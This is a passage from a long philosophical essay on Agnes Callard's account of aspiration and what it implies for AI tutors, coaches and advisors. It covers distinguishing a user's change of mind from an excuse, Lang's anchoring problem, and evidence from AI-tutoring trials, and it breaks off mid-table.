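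Lang replies that this argument defeats only advisors that dictate to their users. He also argues that Callard's account makes decisions unavoidable. He reads Callard as holding that deliberation can't settle an intrinsic conflict, in which case advice can't either, and the aspirant has to decide. That leaves the choice with her, but a suggestion can fill a gap in her aspiration as well as an order can. If the father has no idea of his own about the fourth story and the coach offers a fluent one, he can reject it but has nothing to put in its place.

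In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz raises a related concern about power. The advisor and the user may both have to give reasons, but only the advisor has superhuman recall. If the user denies holding some value, the advisor can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or if she found the pattern in her own diaries, she would be right to take it seriously.

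Lang's comparison works for claims about the past. If the father insists that he never shouts, he should believe the log. It works less well for what he should value next, which no amount of old evidence can settle. The thirty friends would also have formed their views more or less independently, each having seen him in different company, whereas the advisor's 132 occasions all come from one system's record. On some of them, he may have been repeating what the advisor had told him the week before.

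Queloz proposes three political constraints on personalized AI, and Lang largely accepts the first two. The first is that preventing domination should take priority, and Lang agrees that it matters more than perfecting anyone's aspirations. The second is that the public should be able to contest the norms that advisors work by. Lang supports this too, though he is unsure how far democratic control should reach. The third is that some civic burdens should not be personalized at all. Here Lang objects to an advisor pushing civic ideals on a user who doesn't share them, because the advisor would then no longer be personalized.

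### What a coach may suggest

The more plausible limits under the fourth view concern how definite the AI's picture of patience, friendship or good music is, and who gets to check it. A strict version would forbid AI to say anything about what these things are. That would be useless to the father and slightly absurd, since he could learn more from any library book on parenting.

An AI music tutor designed this way could teach the student to follow the cello, which is useful on nearly any view of what loving quartets involves, but it would not score her appreciation. If she asked what she was supposed to be hearing, it would give her the views of several listeners who disagree, such as a critic who cares about structure and a violinist who cares about how the players respond to each other. A human tutor can be more one-sided because his students know he is one man with strong opinions and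 can hear other views from people they meet at concerts.

The father's coach could offer him calm, tolerance and interest as different things people mean by patience, along with compliance, which people sometimes mistake for it. It could then ask him who he knows that is patient and what that person does at bedtime. It may keep the chart if it labels it "evenings when I shouted". After a month it should have him ask his wife and children what has changed, since they may have views that he and the coach have missed. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends part of this approach. Its draft rules describe the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" and have it ask clarifying questions before giving advice. But an aspirant may not be able to answer those questions, and a coach that asks "Do you mean staying calm?" has already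 suggested an answer.

The shy woman's companion needs tighter limits, because it also gives her an example of what a friend is like. It answers at once, never forgets what she said, and never has a bad day that she has to sit through. If she comes to think that good friends are like this, she will find her own friends disappointing, and she may try to meet a standard that no friend could keep up. So the companion shouldn't tell her what a good friend would do about the birthday dinner. It can say that her friend might be hurt, and suggest that she ask another guest how much the evening matters. This view doesn't settle whether the companion should also write the excuse.

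The seller's interest makes all this harder, even when nobody wishes the customer ill. A company might test two versions of its AI coach, one that treats patience as something a parent learns over a few months and another that treats it as a practice that needs a check-in every evening. If the daily version kept more subscribers, the company would ship it. Thousands of fathers would then learn that patience means checking in every evening, though nobody at the company held a view about patience. The seller of an AI companion has a similar reason to prefer whatever idea of friendship a user can practise inside the app.

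Human coaches also earn more from clients who stay, but a coach with twenty clients can't run that experiment, and she has a reputation among people who know one another. A software company has a reputation too, and fathers who improve will recommend its product. That gives the company some incentive to help them improve, but the father judges his improvement by the company's own chart.

Lang's safeguard against such interests is his rule that an advisor should learn only from its user. He admits that getting companies to comply is a separate matter, and that it would be tricky to check whether a "personalized" advisor has someone else's values hidden in it. He would also consider having advisors disclose the theory they are based on, so his own might be sold as "Callardian". The coach's maker could likewise publish its definition of patience, which parents and psychologists could then debate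 in public. The company could also agree not to count return visits as progress, and the father could set an end date in the first week, before he has a streak to protect.

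## Does the aspirant already want what she aspires to?

Defenders of serving the current self can accommodate aspiration by saying that the music student already wants to come to love quartets, so a tutor who helps her do so is satisfying a present desire. Callard would reject this because, on her account, nothing the student now wants fully explains why she sits through the symphony.

Several critics think ordinary motives are enough to explain the student. She might be curious, or already like some of the music, or want to want it. She might trust people who love music, or wish to be the kind of person who does. Callard discusses each of these motives in her book, and she returned to the debate in "Response to Critics" in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in March 2021 (University of Chicago, 2025).

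### Learning to like running

Callard argues that a desire explains only why someone pursues what would satisfy it. The student's mild enjoyment of slow movements explains why she plays one now and then, but not why she works at enjoying music more. As The Philosophers' Magazine describes the difficulty, the student doesn't yet have the desire that would have to motivate her efforts, because that desire is what she is trying to produce.

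Katsafanas replies with his own history as a runner. He used to hate running and wanted to stop the whole time. But he liked being outside, clearing his head and facing a challenge, so he tried to make himself enjoy the running itself. Over time it became easier, which removed a reason against it. He also began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as keeping going in spite of pain. At each stage he had enough reason to run, though the reasons changed. He grants that a single desire can't explain its own growth, but he sees no point in considering desires one at a time, since people rarely act on just one.

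Callard could answer that this is self-cultivation, because the runner valued fresh air and a clear head before he came to like running. That seems only half right, because his pleasure in controlling his own fatigue was new, and nothing he had valued earlier gave him a reason to look for it. But he didn't need to aim at it, because he found it while running for other reasons. Many people probably acquire values this way. A student who goes to concerts because she likes sitting in a quiet hall with a friend may end up loving the music, and we can explain that change without a special kind of reason.

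Katsafanas is also unpersuaded by Callard's point that the student's motives don't simply add up, because he thinks plenty of ordinary motives combine in the same way. A skilled athlete wants to win, and he also wants opponents who might beat him. He wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by making the match harder by stuffing rocks in his socks. He wants a hard match that he can win. The comparison is a good answer to Callard's point about adding, but unlike the student, the athlete understands both things he wants.

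Katsafanas deals with the student's ignorance separately. A man who campaigns for tighter immigration rules may believe he is defending his country's status, while other people see economic anxiety or racism in what he does, but he still acts intentionally. The student can say that music seems valuable to her and that she is trying to find out why. Katsafanas thinks this is enough to make sense of her, and it probably is. Unlike the campaigner, though, she knows her account of her goal is incomplete and expects to replace it, and this difference matters to a tutor.

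### A student who enjoys the music

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want anything. Her music student pinches herself, promises herself chocolate and seeks her teacher's approval, but she hardly ever hears something she likes. Wolfson describes a different student, who has already heard music that caught her interest. She might have been absorbed by a performance, or baffled, put off and intrigued at once, as Wolfson was when he first heard modern free improvisation. She can say she is taking the class because she has been curious ever since that performance, or because other people seem to get far more from music than she does. Wolfson thinks these are adequate reasons for a learner to have.

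Callard allows that the student may be curious "to see what all the fuss is about", but she thinks this desire and others like it rest on valuing music quite weakly. Her argument depends on curiosity being no stronger than the liking behind it, which is doubtful, because someone can spend a whole weekend working out how a card trick is done without caring about cards.

A better objection is that curiosity might end too soon. The student could find out exactly what people admire in quartets, still feel nothing when she hears one, and be disappointed. Wolfson answers this with a point from the classicist M. F. Burnyeat, that a person learns in the strong sense that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it. If the student wants to learn in that sense what is good about quartets, she can't finish learning it without enjoying them. Her curiosity and her aspiration then have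 the same goal. This is the best of the simpler explanations, and it fits the many aspirants who begin with a pleasure they want to understand.

Wolfson also thinks Callard makes no real use of the partial grasp that she says aspirants have. He argues that in her detailed accounts, the student fully understands her ordinary motives but doesn't grasp the value of music at all, so she switches between full understanding and none instead of coming to understand gradually. Callard writes, for example, that a beginner who wants to understand "the structure of matter" has little more in mind than a tinker-toy with labels on it. Wolfson replies that chemists use ball-and-stick models too, so the beginner is already on the right track.

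He is right about the beginner, but he makes too much of her having to pinch herself to stay awake. Callard says that many people partly appreciate a value and act to appreciate it more. A student might love two minutes of a forty-minute symphony and have to pinch herself through the rest. She would fit both descriptions, and her tutor would want to know which two minutes she loved.

### Wanting to want

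Callard denies that the student simply has a desire about her desires, like Frankfurt's addict who wants to be rid of his craving. She argues that approving of a value is not a way of acquiring it. She imagines someone with exactly three values. If he asks whether the first is worth having, he answers as someone who already has it. He could set it aside and ask whether a person with only the other two should have it, but he isn't that person, so the answer doesn't tell him what to value.

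Checking her values for consistency won't help either. In another of Callard's examples, a feminist concludes that she ought to value a kind of political activism but remains as indifferent to it as before.

All this is convincing, but a desire to have a desire could still explain what the student does. Her wish to love quartets doesn't have to amount to loving them, as long as it gets her to class. Callard adds that the student has this wish because of the intrinsic value of music, which she can't yet see. Wolfson points out that she has a more immediate motive, since she already believes that music is good and that she ought to appreciate it, and she is unhappy with herself, perhaps very unhappy, because she doesn't.

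Callard next asks whether a judgment about what one ought to value could start real change. This would be self-cultivation, and she objects to it with Strawson's dilemma: either the old values already implied the new one, or the new one came by luck. She considers the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can commit themselves to one course when their values leave several equally good. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man must choose between fighting for his country and staying with his mother. Callard says that if he already cares deeply about both and chooses his mother, he is developing a love he already had, which leaves open how he came to have it.

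This regress is a problem for anyone who thinks people create their own values from the beginning. Wolfson holds instead that a new interest starts with something outside the person, and Callard allows that aspiration begins before the aspirant has control over it. If both sides accept that, they can also accept that an old motive keeps the student in her seat while a new value develops.

Callard's remarks about resolutions are more useful to a tutor. A smoker who decides after careful thought to quit has reason to keep to his decision later, because he could judge better when he made it than he can when he craves a cigarette, so self-cultivation makes sense in his case. But the student who enrolled in September could judge quartets no better then than she will in December. A tutor who holds her to her original description of what she wanted is relying on a judgment she made when she knew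 least about music.

### Trusting music lovers, and wishing to be one

Katsafanas suggests that the student can point to people she respects who value music and say she is trying to understand why they do. He observes that all Callard's aspirants have such models, and that she never discusses anyone who aspires to appreciate something nobody else values. Her aspirants may therefore rely on trust more than she allows.

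Callard comes closest to an answer with her claim that an aspirant can't leave the missing knowledge with a mentor. This shows that trust isn't enough to complete the aspiration, though it could still explain why the student starts and why she puts up with dull weeks. But trust alone doesn't explain why she develops one interest and not others. She presumably believes stamp collectors when they tell her that stamps are fascinating, yet she doesn't collect them. Wolfson accepts that something further must explain the difference, and he thinks the student may be unable to name it.

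Callard also treats reliance on other people's assessments as a mark of aspiration. But Wolfson notes that a social climber who wants to talk plausibly about wine relies on them just as much, and that someone can aspire without them, as the blues singer Paul Pena did when he taught himself Tuvan throat singing. So a tutor can't conclude that a student is aspiring just because she keeps asking how she is doing.

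The least flattering explanation is that the student wants to be a music lover but has little interest in music. Wolfson thinks this best fits Callard's own description of her. She feels guilty about failing to appreciate something she believes is good, and her motives would be the same if that thing were not music. He adds that this would explain the philosopher Kate Manne's complaint that most of Callard's examples are rather upmarket pursuits.

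Callard would reply that aspirants are more self-oriented than they should be. That explains why a real aspirant might watch herself, but a vain person would too. A fairer test is whether the student would be content if everyone wrongly believed that she loved quartets. If she would, she has an ambition. If she would feel like a fraud, then being a music lover, for her, includes loving the music, and we still have to explain why she wants to love it.

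An aspirant may not know whether she already wants what she aspires to. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, agrees with Callard that trying to like yoga differs from pretending to like it, but doubts that people can easily tell which they are doing. A beginner may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends may wonder too, since people are under pressure to want kale instead of doughnuts.

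Looking back on a change doesn't always show that the person aspired to it. Someone who gets up early to exercise, because she has no other time, may notice months later that she has become a morning person. She might have seen some of the advantages along the way, though she never set out to change. Thomason suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how many changes are as deliberate as Callard's examples. That is a reason for helpers not to assume that everyone who is changing is trying to become a particular kind of person.

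Thomason also questions Callard's claim that nobody can aspire to be a gangster because being one has no value to aspire to. The singer Lemmy Kilmister wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, which the band could work toward by playing faster and turning up the amplifiers. Many people would struggle to say what is good about that goal. If a tutor helps only those he considers real aspirants, he will be choosing whom to help by his own taste.

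### Anne, Sue and reasons internalism

Internalists about reasons hold that a person's reasons must be ones she could reach by deliberating from her present motives. A thirsty woman has a reason to go to the café round the corner even if she doesn't know it is there, since she would want to go if she found out. Bernard Williams, the philosopher best known for this view, understood deliberation broadly enough to include imagination.

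Callard thinks even this is too narrow for proleptic reasons. However freely the student deliberates, she can't grasp the intrinsic value of music by imagining it, because she would already need to appreciate music to do that. So she either can't get from her present motives to that value, or can get there only by a process that isn't rational.

If Callard is right, people often act rationally on reasons that internalists say they cannot have. The dispute is usually about someone who won't change, such as a cruel man who doesn't care about being kind. When a critic says he has a reason to be kind anyway, an internalist can dismiss this as a way of telling him off. The same claim about the student is harder to dismiss, because she is already doing what she is said to have a reason to do. Wolfson replies that her ordinary motives get her to do her homework, so internalists lose nothing by denying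 that she also has the reason Callard describes.

Callard's main example is a pair of listeners, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with that, while Anne aspires to enjoy it more, so only Anne has a reason to take a music appreciation class. Their equal enjoyment can't explain this difference. Wolfson answers that only Anne is dissatisfied, and that dissatisfaction is a present motive like any other.

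Wolfson's argument is the stronger one here. Anne already has a reason to enrol, because she can see that a class might help with her dissatisfaction. She doesn't have to work out the full worth of music first. As she learns more, her desire to listen may also grow, which would give her further reasons that internalists can accept too.

But Anne can't tell from her dissatisfaction what would relieve it. She might think she wants to recognise more composers, and discover in the spring that she enjoys music most when she stops trying to guess who wrote it. Her present motives can explain her effort even if no one can tell from them when it has succeeded. So Callard could be wrong about why aspirants act and still be right that the later self sets the standard for success.

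This largely supports defenders of the current self. The student already wishes to love quartets, so a tutor who serves that wish isn't overruling her on behalf of someone else. The wish is unusual, though, because she can't yet recognise what would fulfil it. A tutor who gives her whatever she asks for each week may therefore fail to fulfil it.

### What the tutor should do about it

The explanations call for somewhat different lessons.

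| What mainly brings the student to class | What her tutor should do |
|---|---|
| Curiosity about what others hear | Show her what they hear, and give her long enough to find out whether she enjoys it |
| A liking for a few pieces | Begin with those pieces and move on to others like them |
| A wish to want music | Spend the hour listening, since arguments for music will only strengthen a wish she already has |
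| Trust in people who love music | Introduce her to some of them, including ones who disagree |
| A wish to be a music lover | Ask whether she would still come if nobody knew about it |
| A value she only partly grasps, as Callard holds | Treat her description of her goal as a first attempt, and change the lessons as it changes |

A real student will probably fit several rows, and as Thomason's yoga beginner shows, she may be wrong about which. The tutor can do much of his job without knowing. On any of these accounts, he should ask what first interested her, keep the early pieces short and not conclude too much from one bored evening. When her enthusiasm flags in the fifth week, Wolfson would have her remember what made her want to take the class. A tutor who agrees with Callard could do that too, and would also accept her needing some chocolate to keep going.

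The accounts lead to different advice once the student's original motive is gone. Suppose that by February she can follow a quartet closely, knows why people admire it and is no longer curious, but enjoys it only a little. If she came only out of curiosity, the lessons have succeeded. Wolfson would add that she can be an aspirant and still find out that she isn't very interested in music. On Callard's account, the tutor has reason to wonder whether she has stopped partway, so he might tell her once that he thinks there is more to hear, then let her decide whether to go on.

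The choice of account matters less for the father. His love for his children already explains why he goes to the coach, and she can remind him of that love after a bad evening. She needs Callard's account mainly for its warning that his idea of patience may change.

The shy woman is a harder case, because making a friend is one of Callard's own examples of aspiration. Wolfson asks whether Callard really means that people who are becoming friends can't respond properly to each other's feelings. He thinks people whose interest has been aroused don't watch themselves the way she describes. Callard thinks they do but shouldn't. So on either view, the companion should ask the woman less often how her efforts at friendship are going, and more often what she knows about the friend whose birthday it is.

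## Telling a change of mind from an excuse

Suppose the music student tells her tutor in February that she no longer wants to love quartets. If she means it, he should stop trying to help her love them, but if she is only discouraged after a bad lesson, stopping would mean giving up on something she still wants. He has to judge which is true whether or not Callard is right about why she enrolled.

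Lang calls the difficulty of telling a change of mind from an excuse the Anchoring Problem. An AI advisor can "drop anchor", which means keeping to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon", which means adopting whatever values and aspirations the user now reports. An advisor that always drops anchor will treat people who have really changed as though they hadn't, while one that always chases the horizon will accept every whim and release people from their aspirations when these are hardest to keep.

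Lang returns to the homestay dinner, where the guest is now a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again. The advisor, working from its model of the person he wants to become, reminds him of this hope. He answers that he doesn't identify with that picture. He isn't asking the advisor to put his present wishes first. He is telling it that it has his aspiration wrong. Lang sees three possible explanations:

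- **The model was wrong.** Perhaps the guest once avoided meat to save money, and the advisor took this for a moral objection.
- **He has changed.** He did object to eating animals, and he no longer does.
- **He is excusing a lapse.** He still thinks he shouldn't eat meat, but he wants the stew and disowns the aspiration so that he can enjoy it. He may believe what he is saying.

Lang expects people to say "I never thought that" when the model was wrong and "I no longer think that" when they have changed, so the wording should separate the two honest cases. But someone making an excuse can say either. He worries most about people who go from "I find this too hard" to "this asks too much of anyone". Sometimes the aspiration does ask too much, and they found that out by trying to live by it. But most serious aspirations feel too hard at some point, so that feeling alone is poor evidence that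 one asks too much.

There is some evidence that failure makes people think less of a goal. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six experiments with 1,304 people, which Pedersen (2020) describes in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* They randomly gave participants good or poor feedback, in most experiments on a practice trial of a cognitive test. People who received poor feedback dismissed the value of future success. Because the feedback was random, they could not have learned anything from it about what the goal was worth. Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* compares this response to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But a test score is very different from a moral conviction, and a man who has struggled through a year without meat may have learned something from it.

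Lang's list also leaves out a common case, in which the guest still thinks that eating meat is wrong but has openly decided to stop trying to give it up. *Vegetarianism and Moral Self-Deception* quotes a survey of former vegetarians, about half of whom had given up meat for ethical reasons. Only two said that a change in their views about killing animals had led them back to meat, and most still cared about animals. Most had kept the value and dropped the aspiration. If one of them told an advisor "that's not me any more", it would be unfair to call this an excuse and wrong to record it as a change of values.

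### The cookie and the stew

To recognise an excuse, Lang relies on Callard's account of akrasia. Socrates denied that akrasia happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts his claim that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard explained the puzzle with a dieter who eats a cookie she knows she shouldn't eat. If she eats it intentionally, she must have a reason. The standard view is that her reason is the taste, even though she has judged that her health matters more. Callard objects that this counts the taste twice, because the dieter already considered it when she decided against the cookie.

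Callard concludes that the dieter acts on a reason she could not take into account when she deliberated. Callard explains this by intrinsic conflict, the same clash between two ways of valuing that divides the music student. Lang applies the idea to the vegetarian. The vegetarian decides what to eat from his dominant way of valuing, in which the taste of an animal is no reason to eat it, although it is a good reason in his subordinate way of valuing. He can't take up both at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as both animals at once. At the table he acts from the subordinate outlook, while still able to say that he knows better. Callard thinks this outlook is usually left over from childhood, when immediate pleasure mattered most. Aspirants work to resolve such a conflict, while akratic people have left it unresolved.

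If Callard is right, the guest's denial may be sincere. When the stew is in front of him, the case against meat seems like somebody else's opinion, but it may seem like his own again by breakfast. A helper therefore shouldn't treat an excuse as a lie, and has a good reason to ask again when the guest isn't hungry.

*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia (2014)* gives a different account of akrasia. It argues that a person can make two best judgments at once and acts akratically when he follows the less comprehensive one. The guest might judge that he should eat, given the host and the stew, and also that he shouldn't, given everything he cares about. On this account, the helper could ask him what he left out of the narrower judgment. Callard would expect that question to help little, because she doesn't think deliberation can settle the conflict.

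The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which he defines as irrationally failing to stick to a resolution. *Receptivity and the Will* uses his definition and argues that the hard part is reopening a decision only when the self who made it was untrustworthy. By that test, the helper should ask whether the guest gave up meat after months of thought or in the week after a documentary. The test counts against aspirations, because people always form them before they know much about the value they aspire to. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which account the helper should use either. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May concluded that people apply the term loosely, influenced by several factors.

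### Guilt, estrangement and Huckleberry Finn

Lang proposes two signs for an advisor to look for. If the person feels guilty or that he has betrayed himself, he is probably acting against a value he still holds. If the aspiration now feels foreign to him, he has probably changed. Lang treats both signs as evidence that can be outweighed. He also gives the dominant outlook the benefit of the doubt, because the person has thought about it and endorsed it.

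In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for runaways. He feels guilty because he believes he is doing wrong. An advisor that took his guilt as a sign of akrasia would conclude that his better judgment was to hand Jim over, and might help him find the resolve to do it. But Huck's sympathy for Jim is a better guide than the principles he was brought up with. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia. Lang discusses it and allows that a subordinate outlook may be a new aspiration that the person can't yet defend.

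People can feel guilty about giving up a value as well as about betraying one they still hold. A woman who grew up in a strict church may feel guilty the first Sunday she stays in bed, even if she stopped believing years earlier. The guest may feel guilty only because he promised his sister that he would give up meat. Asking him whom he thinks he has let down would help, since guilt about the animal is better evidence than guilt about his sister that he still aspires to give up meat.

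The absence of guilt is also weak evidence of a change of mind. For *When vegetarians eat meat*, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama surveyed 243 vegetarians about breaking their diets. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Eating Meat To Fit In*, just over half reacted negatively, most often with guilt, and 22% found it a positive experience. They still called themselves vegetarians, so an advisor that required guilt as proof would have dismissed the aspiration of many of them. Many had eaten meat mainly to fit in, which is close to the guest's situation. They also tended to play down ethical motives and cite health instead, as Lang might have predicted.

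Estrangement is especially weak evidence in aspirants. Callard holds that an aspirant neither identifies with the outlook she is trying to acquire nor is alienated from it. Quartets felt foreign to the music student in her first week, so the tutor learns little if they still feel foreign in her fifth. He would learn more if she had begun to feel at home with them and then lost the feeling. Even then, she might be depressed and feel cut off from everything she used to enjoy, in which case he shouldn't conclude anything about quartets.

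If the guest makes himself refuse the stew, that does not prove much either, because he may be keeping to a plan he no longer believes in. Koi (2026) discusses the view that self-control is a separate faculty, which people need not use in line with their own judgment.

### What the guest has to explain

Since no feeling settles the matter, Lang has the advisor and the user reason about it together. If the guest had an aspiration last month, the advisor expects him to have it now unless something has changed. It needs more explanation for a change that is abrupt, large and poorly explained than for a small one with an obvious motive. The advisor might ask what he was thinking when it mentioned his hope, whether giving up meat had felt too hard before, and what is different this time. If his answers don't satisfy it, Lang lets the advisor refuse to revise its model of him but not veto what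 he does, so he can still eat the stew.

The conversation can end with a revised commitment instead of a win for either side. Lang's example is a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever brings about the most good overall, and comes to find this too demanding. He may turn out to believe only that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. The guest might similarly find that he doesn't want to buy meat but is happy to eat what a host has cooked. An advisor that could only keep or delete "vegetarian" would miss this possibility.

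The rule about abrupt changes makes sense, but it sometimes flags the wrong people. Someone might see a thing differently overnight, as Ullmann-Margalit's converts do, and be unable to explain why. Lang would count a transformative experience as a strong justification, but the user still has to describe it. But a man who allows himself fish in March, chicken in June and bacon by December never makes a change large enough to prompt a hard question. People often make excuses gradually, so the advisor should also compare what he says now with what he said a year ago.

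Declining to revise its model of the guest also gives the advisor more power than it might seem. The guest can ignore an advisor that only talks, but one that also plans his meals and orders his shopping will keep buying lentils based on the old model. In that case, the advisor should let him change the order without having to win an argument first.

### When pressing is worth the risk

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show how sure an advisor needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that the guest's disavowal is an excuse. The advisor can release him from the aspiration or press him to keep it. If he still holds the aspiration, releasing him does 2 units of harm, because he loses some progress but can start again next month. If he has outgrown it, pressing him does 6 units, because he has to defend his own account of himself and might give in and go back to a life he had left.

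Releasing him has an expected cost of 2*p*, and pressing him has an expected cost of 6(1 − *p*). Pressing is better only if

2*p* > 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.75.

At even odds, pressing has an expected loss of 3 and releasing has an expected loss of 1, so the advisor should at least stop pressing. Lang would have it leave its model alone when it can't tell what has happened. The advisor could do both by keeping the aspiration on record and marking it "on hold".

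The answer depends heavily on how much harm each mistake would do. If the father announces that patience is overrated, mistakenly releasing him from his aspiration will hurt his children. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would fall to 0.25. There is some reason to take seriously the harm of pressing someone to keep a personal goal. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* reports on a review of 235 studies, which found that adjusting a goal after a setback is often better than persisting. But adjusting a goal can mean less than giving it up, and an average over many goals can't show whether this guest still holds the aspiration.

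A helper can also press wrongly because it is overconfident. Suppose it puts *p*, the probability that the person is making an excuse, at 0.8 and presses, but in cases like this people are making excuses only 60% of the time. It expects pressing to do 1.2 units of harm, but the true figure is 2.4, twice the harm of releasing. It may never discover the error, because people it has wrongly pressed may comply or stop using it.

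An advisor can often do better by asking a question. Suppose 100 guests disown their aspiration to give up meat, and 60 of them are making an excuse while 40 have changed their minds. The advisor asks each of them, "If giving up meat were easy, would you want to?" Suppose 80% of those making an excuse say yes, as do 20% of those who have changed their minds. The advisor presses everyone who says yes to keep the aspiration and lets the rest drop it.

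| What the advisor does | Mistakes among 100 guests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Releases everyone | 60 live aspirations released | 120 |
| Presses everyone | 40 outgrown aspirations pressed | 240 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | 12 live aspirations released, 8 outgrown ones pressed | 72, plus the cost of asking |

Asking is worthwhile here if it makes each guest worse off by less than 0.48. It helps only when the answer could change what the advisor does, which with these figures requires *p* to be between about 0.43 and 0.92. Below that range, the advisor should release the guest whatever he says, so the question would only annoy him. The question also fails to identify someone who would love giving up meat to be easy but has reasonably decided that it isn't worth the trouble. He will say yes, and the advisor should accept his decision anyway.

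Waiting can be even better, because the guest has to decide tonight whether to eat the stew, but not whether he is still an aspiring vegetarian. The advisor can drop the subject at dinner and ask on Thursday, when the guest isn't hungry and his host isn't watching. A week off from trying to give up meat does little harm, but a week of drinking could do great harm to a man who has just stopped, so his advisor should ask sooner.

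### Whether he owes the advisor a reason

People usually owe explanations to those they have made promises to or whose lives they affect. If the guest's sister has been cooking separate meals for him, she can fairly ask why he has changed his mind. An AI advisor has no such claim, since its plans don't depend on his. Lang could reply that the guest chose an advisor that would question him, so he is really answering to himself. This is a good reply, but it also means he can excuse himself from answering. His reason may be an illness or a death in the family that he may not want to type into an app.

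Demanding reasons also favours people who are good at giving them. An articulate man can make a persuasive case for the stew in two minutes, while somebody who has really changed may only manage "I don't know, it's just gone". Lang accepts that some people cannot say why they now value things differently, and he suggests further work on advisors for users who lack self-insight or the capacity for long discussion. But many otherwise articulate aspirants have the same difficulty with the thing they aspire to. So the advisor should treat a plain, repeated "no" as evidence, even with no argument attached. The same answer from the guest on three calm mornings is better evidence than a persuasive argument at dinner.

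Lang wants users to justify only the change, not the new values, but he concedes in a footnote that the two can overlap. To explain why he no longer objects to meat, the guest will probably say what he now thinks about animals, and the advisor may end up judging those views instead of the change.

### Changing the rules of change

The guest might also reject the theory behind the questions. He could say that he used to take guilt as a sign of what he really believed, and now thinks it is mostly habit. Lang considered letting users personalise the advisor's theory of value change, so that one might have Callard's and another Davidson's, but decided against it. The advisor would have to use its current theory to judge whether a user's new theory was a legitimate change. Lang argues that if the advisor approved the new theory, it would give up the authority by which it had approved the change.

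Lang therefore keeps the theory fixed. In his reply to Queloz, he compares it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's "hinge" propositions, which people have to leave undoubted to have an intelligible conversation at all. He gives formal logic and basic rules of evidence as other examples. The comparison overstates how necessary the theory is, because people can hardly argue without logic but argue about values every day without agreeing on what akrasia is.

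The regress may also be less serious than Lang thinks. A club whose rules require a two-thirds vote can decide, by two-thirds, to require only a simple majority from then on, and that vote remains valid after the old rule is gone. Unlike a club rule, a theory of value change is supposed to be true as well as agreed, so if the old theory is false, the fact that it permits a new one is little evidence for the new one. But a user who wants to change theories needs an orderly way to switch, not a proof of the new theory from the old one.

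The practical danger is that he will change the advisor's theory just to win an argument. At the table, he could tell it that his latest word always counts from now on, and then say he wants stew. The advisor could prevent this by letting him change its theory whenever he likes but waiting until the following week to apply the change. If he no longer trusts it to judge even that, he can delete it, and no theory of value change should prevent him from doing so.

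### How people let each other stop

The law already lets people revise wills, divorce and withdraw consent, which Lang takes as a sign that people accept changes of value as real. They usually have to explain little about such a change. The legal checks are mostly on capacity and timing, and they are lighter where delay would do more harm. Someone who rewrites her will generally has to be of sound mind and follow the formalities, but she doesn't have to prove that her feelings about an heir have changed. Many legal systems make couples wait before a divorce is final, but withdrawing consent to an operation takes effect at once, because a waiting period would defeat its purpose.

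A coach can make a similar arrangement with a client before any disagreement arises. The father and his coach might agree in the first week that he can stop at any time by sending her a message. She would then offer him one last meeting, at least three days later and not straight after a bad bedtime. If he came, she would ask whether he would still want to be patient if it came easily to him, and what he would like to keep from their work. He could decline the meeting, and she would not offer it again.

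This fits Lang's view that an aspiration includes wishes about how to pursue it, which he calls meta-aspirations. He adds that users can revise these too, so the father could disown the agreement along with the aspiration. That matters less if the agreement requires very little of him. An AI coach could keep to the same terms if it really stops. It shouldn't keep working from its old picture of the patient father in case he changes his mind, or add breathing exercises to its answers about his tax return.

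## Whether help aimed at the ideal self works: tutors, coaches and recommenders

The tutor who stays with quartets and the tutor who switches to film scores are each predicting how the lessons will affect the student. Researchers have tested similar predictions with maths tutors, coaching apps and news recommenders. Some studies compare help that gives people what they ask for now with help built around something they want in the longer run. Others only follow people who used a coach.

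In trials, researchers have mostly measured performance, behaviour and satisfaction, all of which can improve without people coming to value what they are learning about. After a year of lessons, the music student might be able to follow the cello, but her classmate could learn to do that for the grade. She might buy concert tickets, but people also do that to please their partners. She might say that she is pleased with her tutor, but a year of film scores might have pleased her just as much. A music lover also enjoys what she hears and minds missing a concert, which is harder to put in a questionnaire.

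### Question six in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a situation much like that of the learner who wants the answer to question six. Their experiment involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty ordinary classes in the ninth to eleventh grades, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, the pupils first practised problems on material they had already covered, with their notes and textbook available, and then took an exam without help.

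The researchers randomly assigned pupils to practise with no AI, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), or with a version built to protect learning ("GPT Tutor"). Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. Edutopia explains that, for GPT Tutor, teachers supplied common mistakes and advice on responding to them, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to give hints but not the answer.

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with GPT Base got 48% better grades in practice, and those with GPT Tutor got 127% better grades. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils did 17% worse than pupils who had never had a chatbot, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as them. If a pupil without AI would have scored 30 out of 100 both times, the percentages work out like this:

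| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
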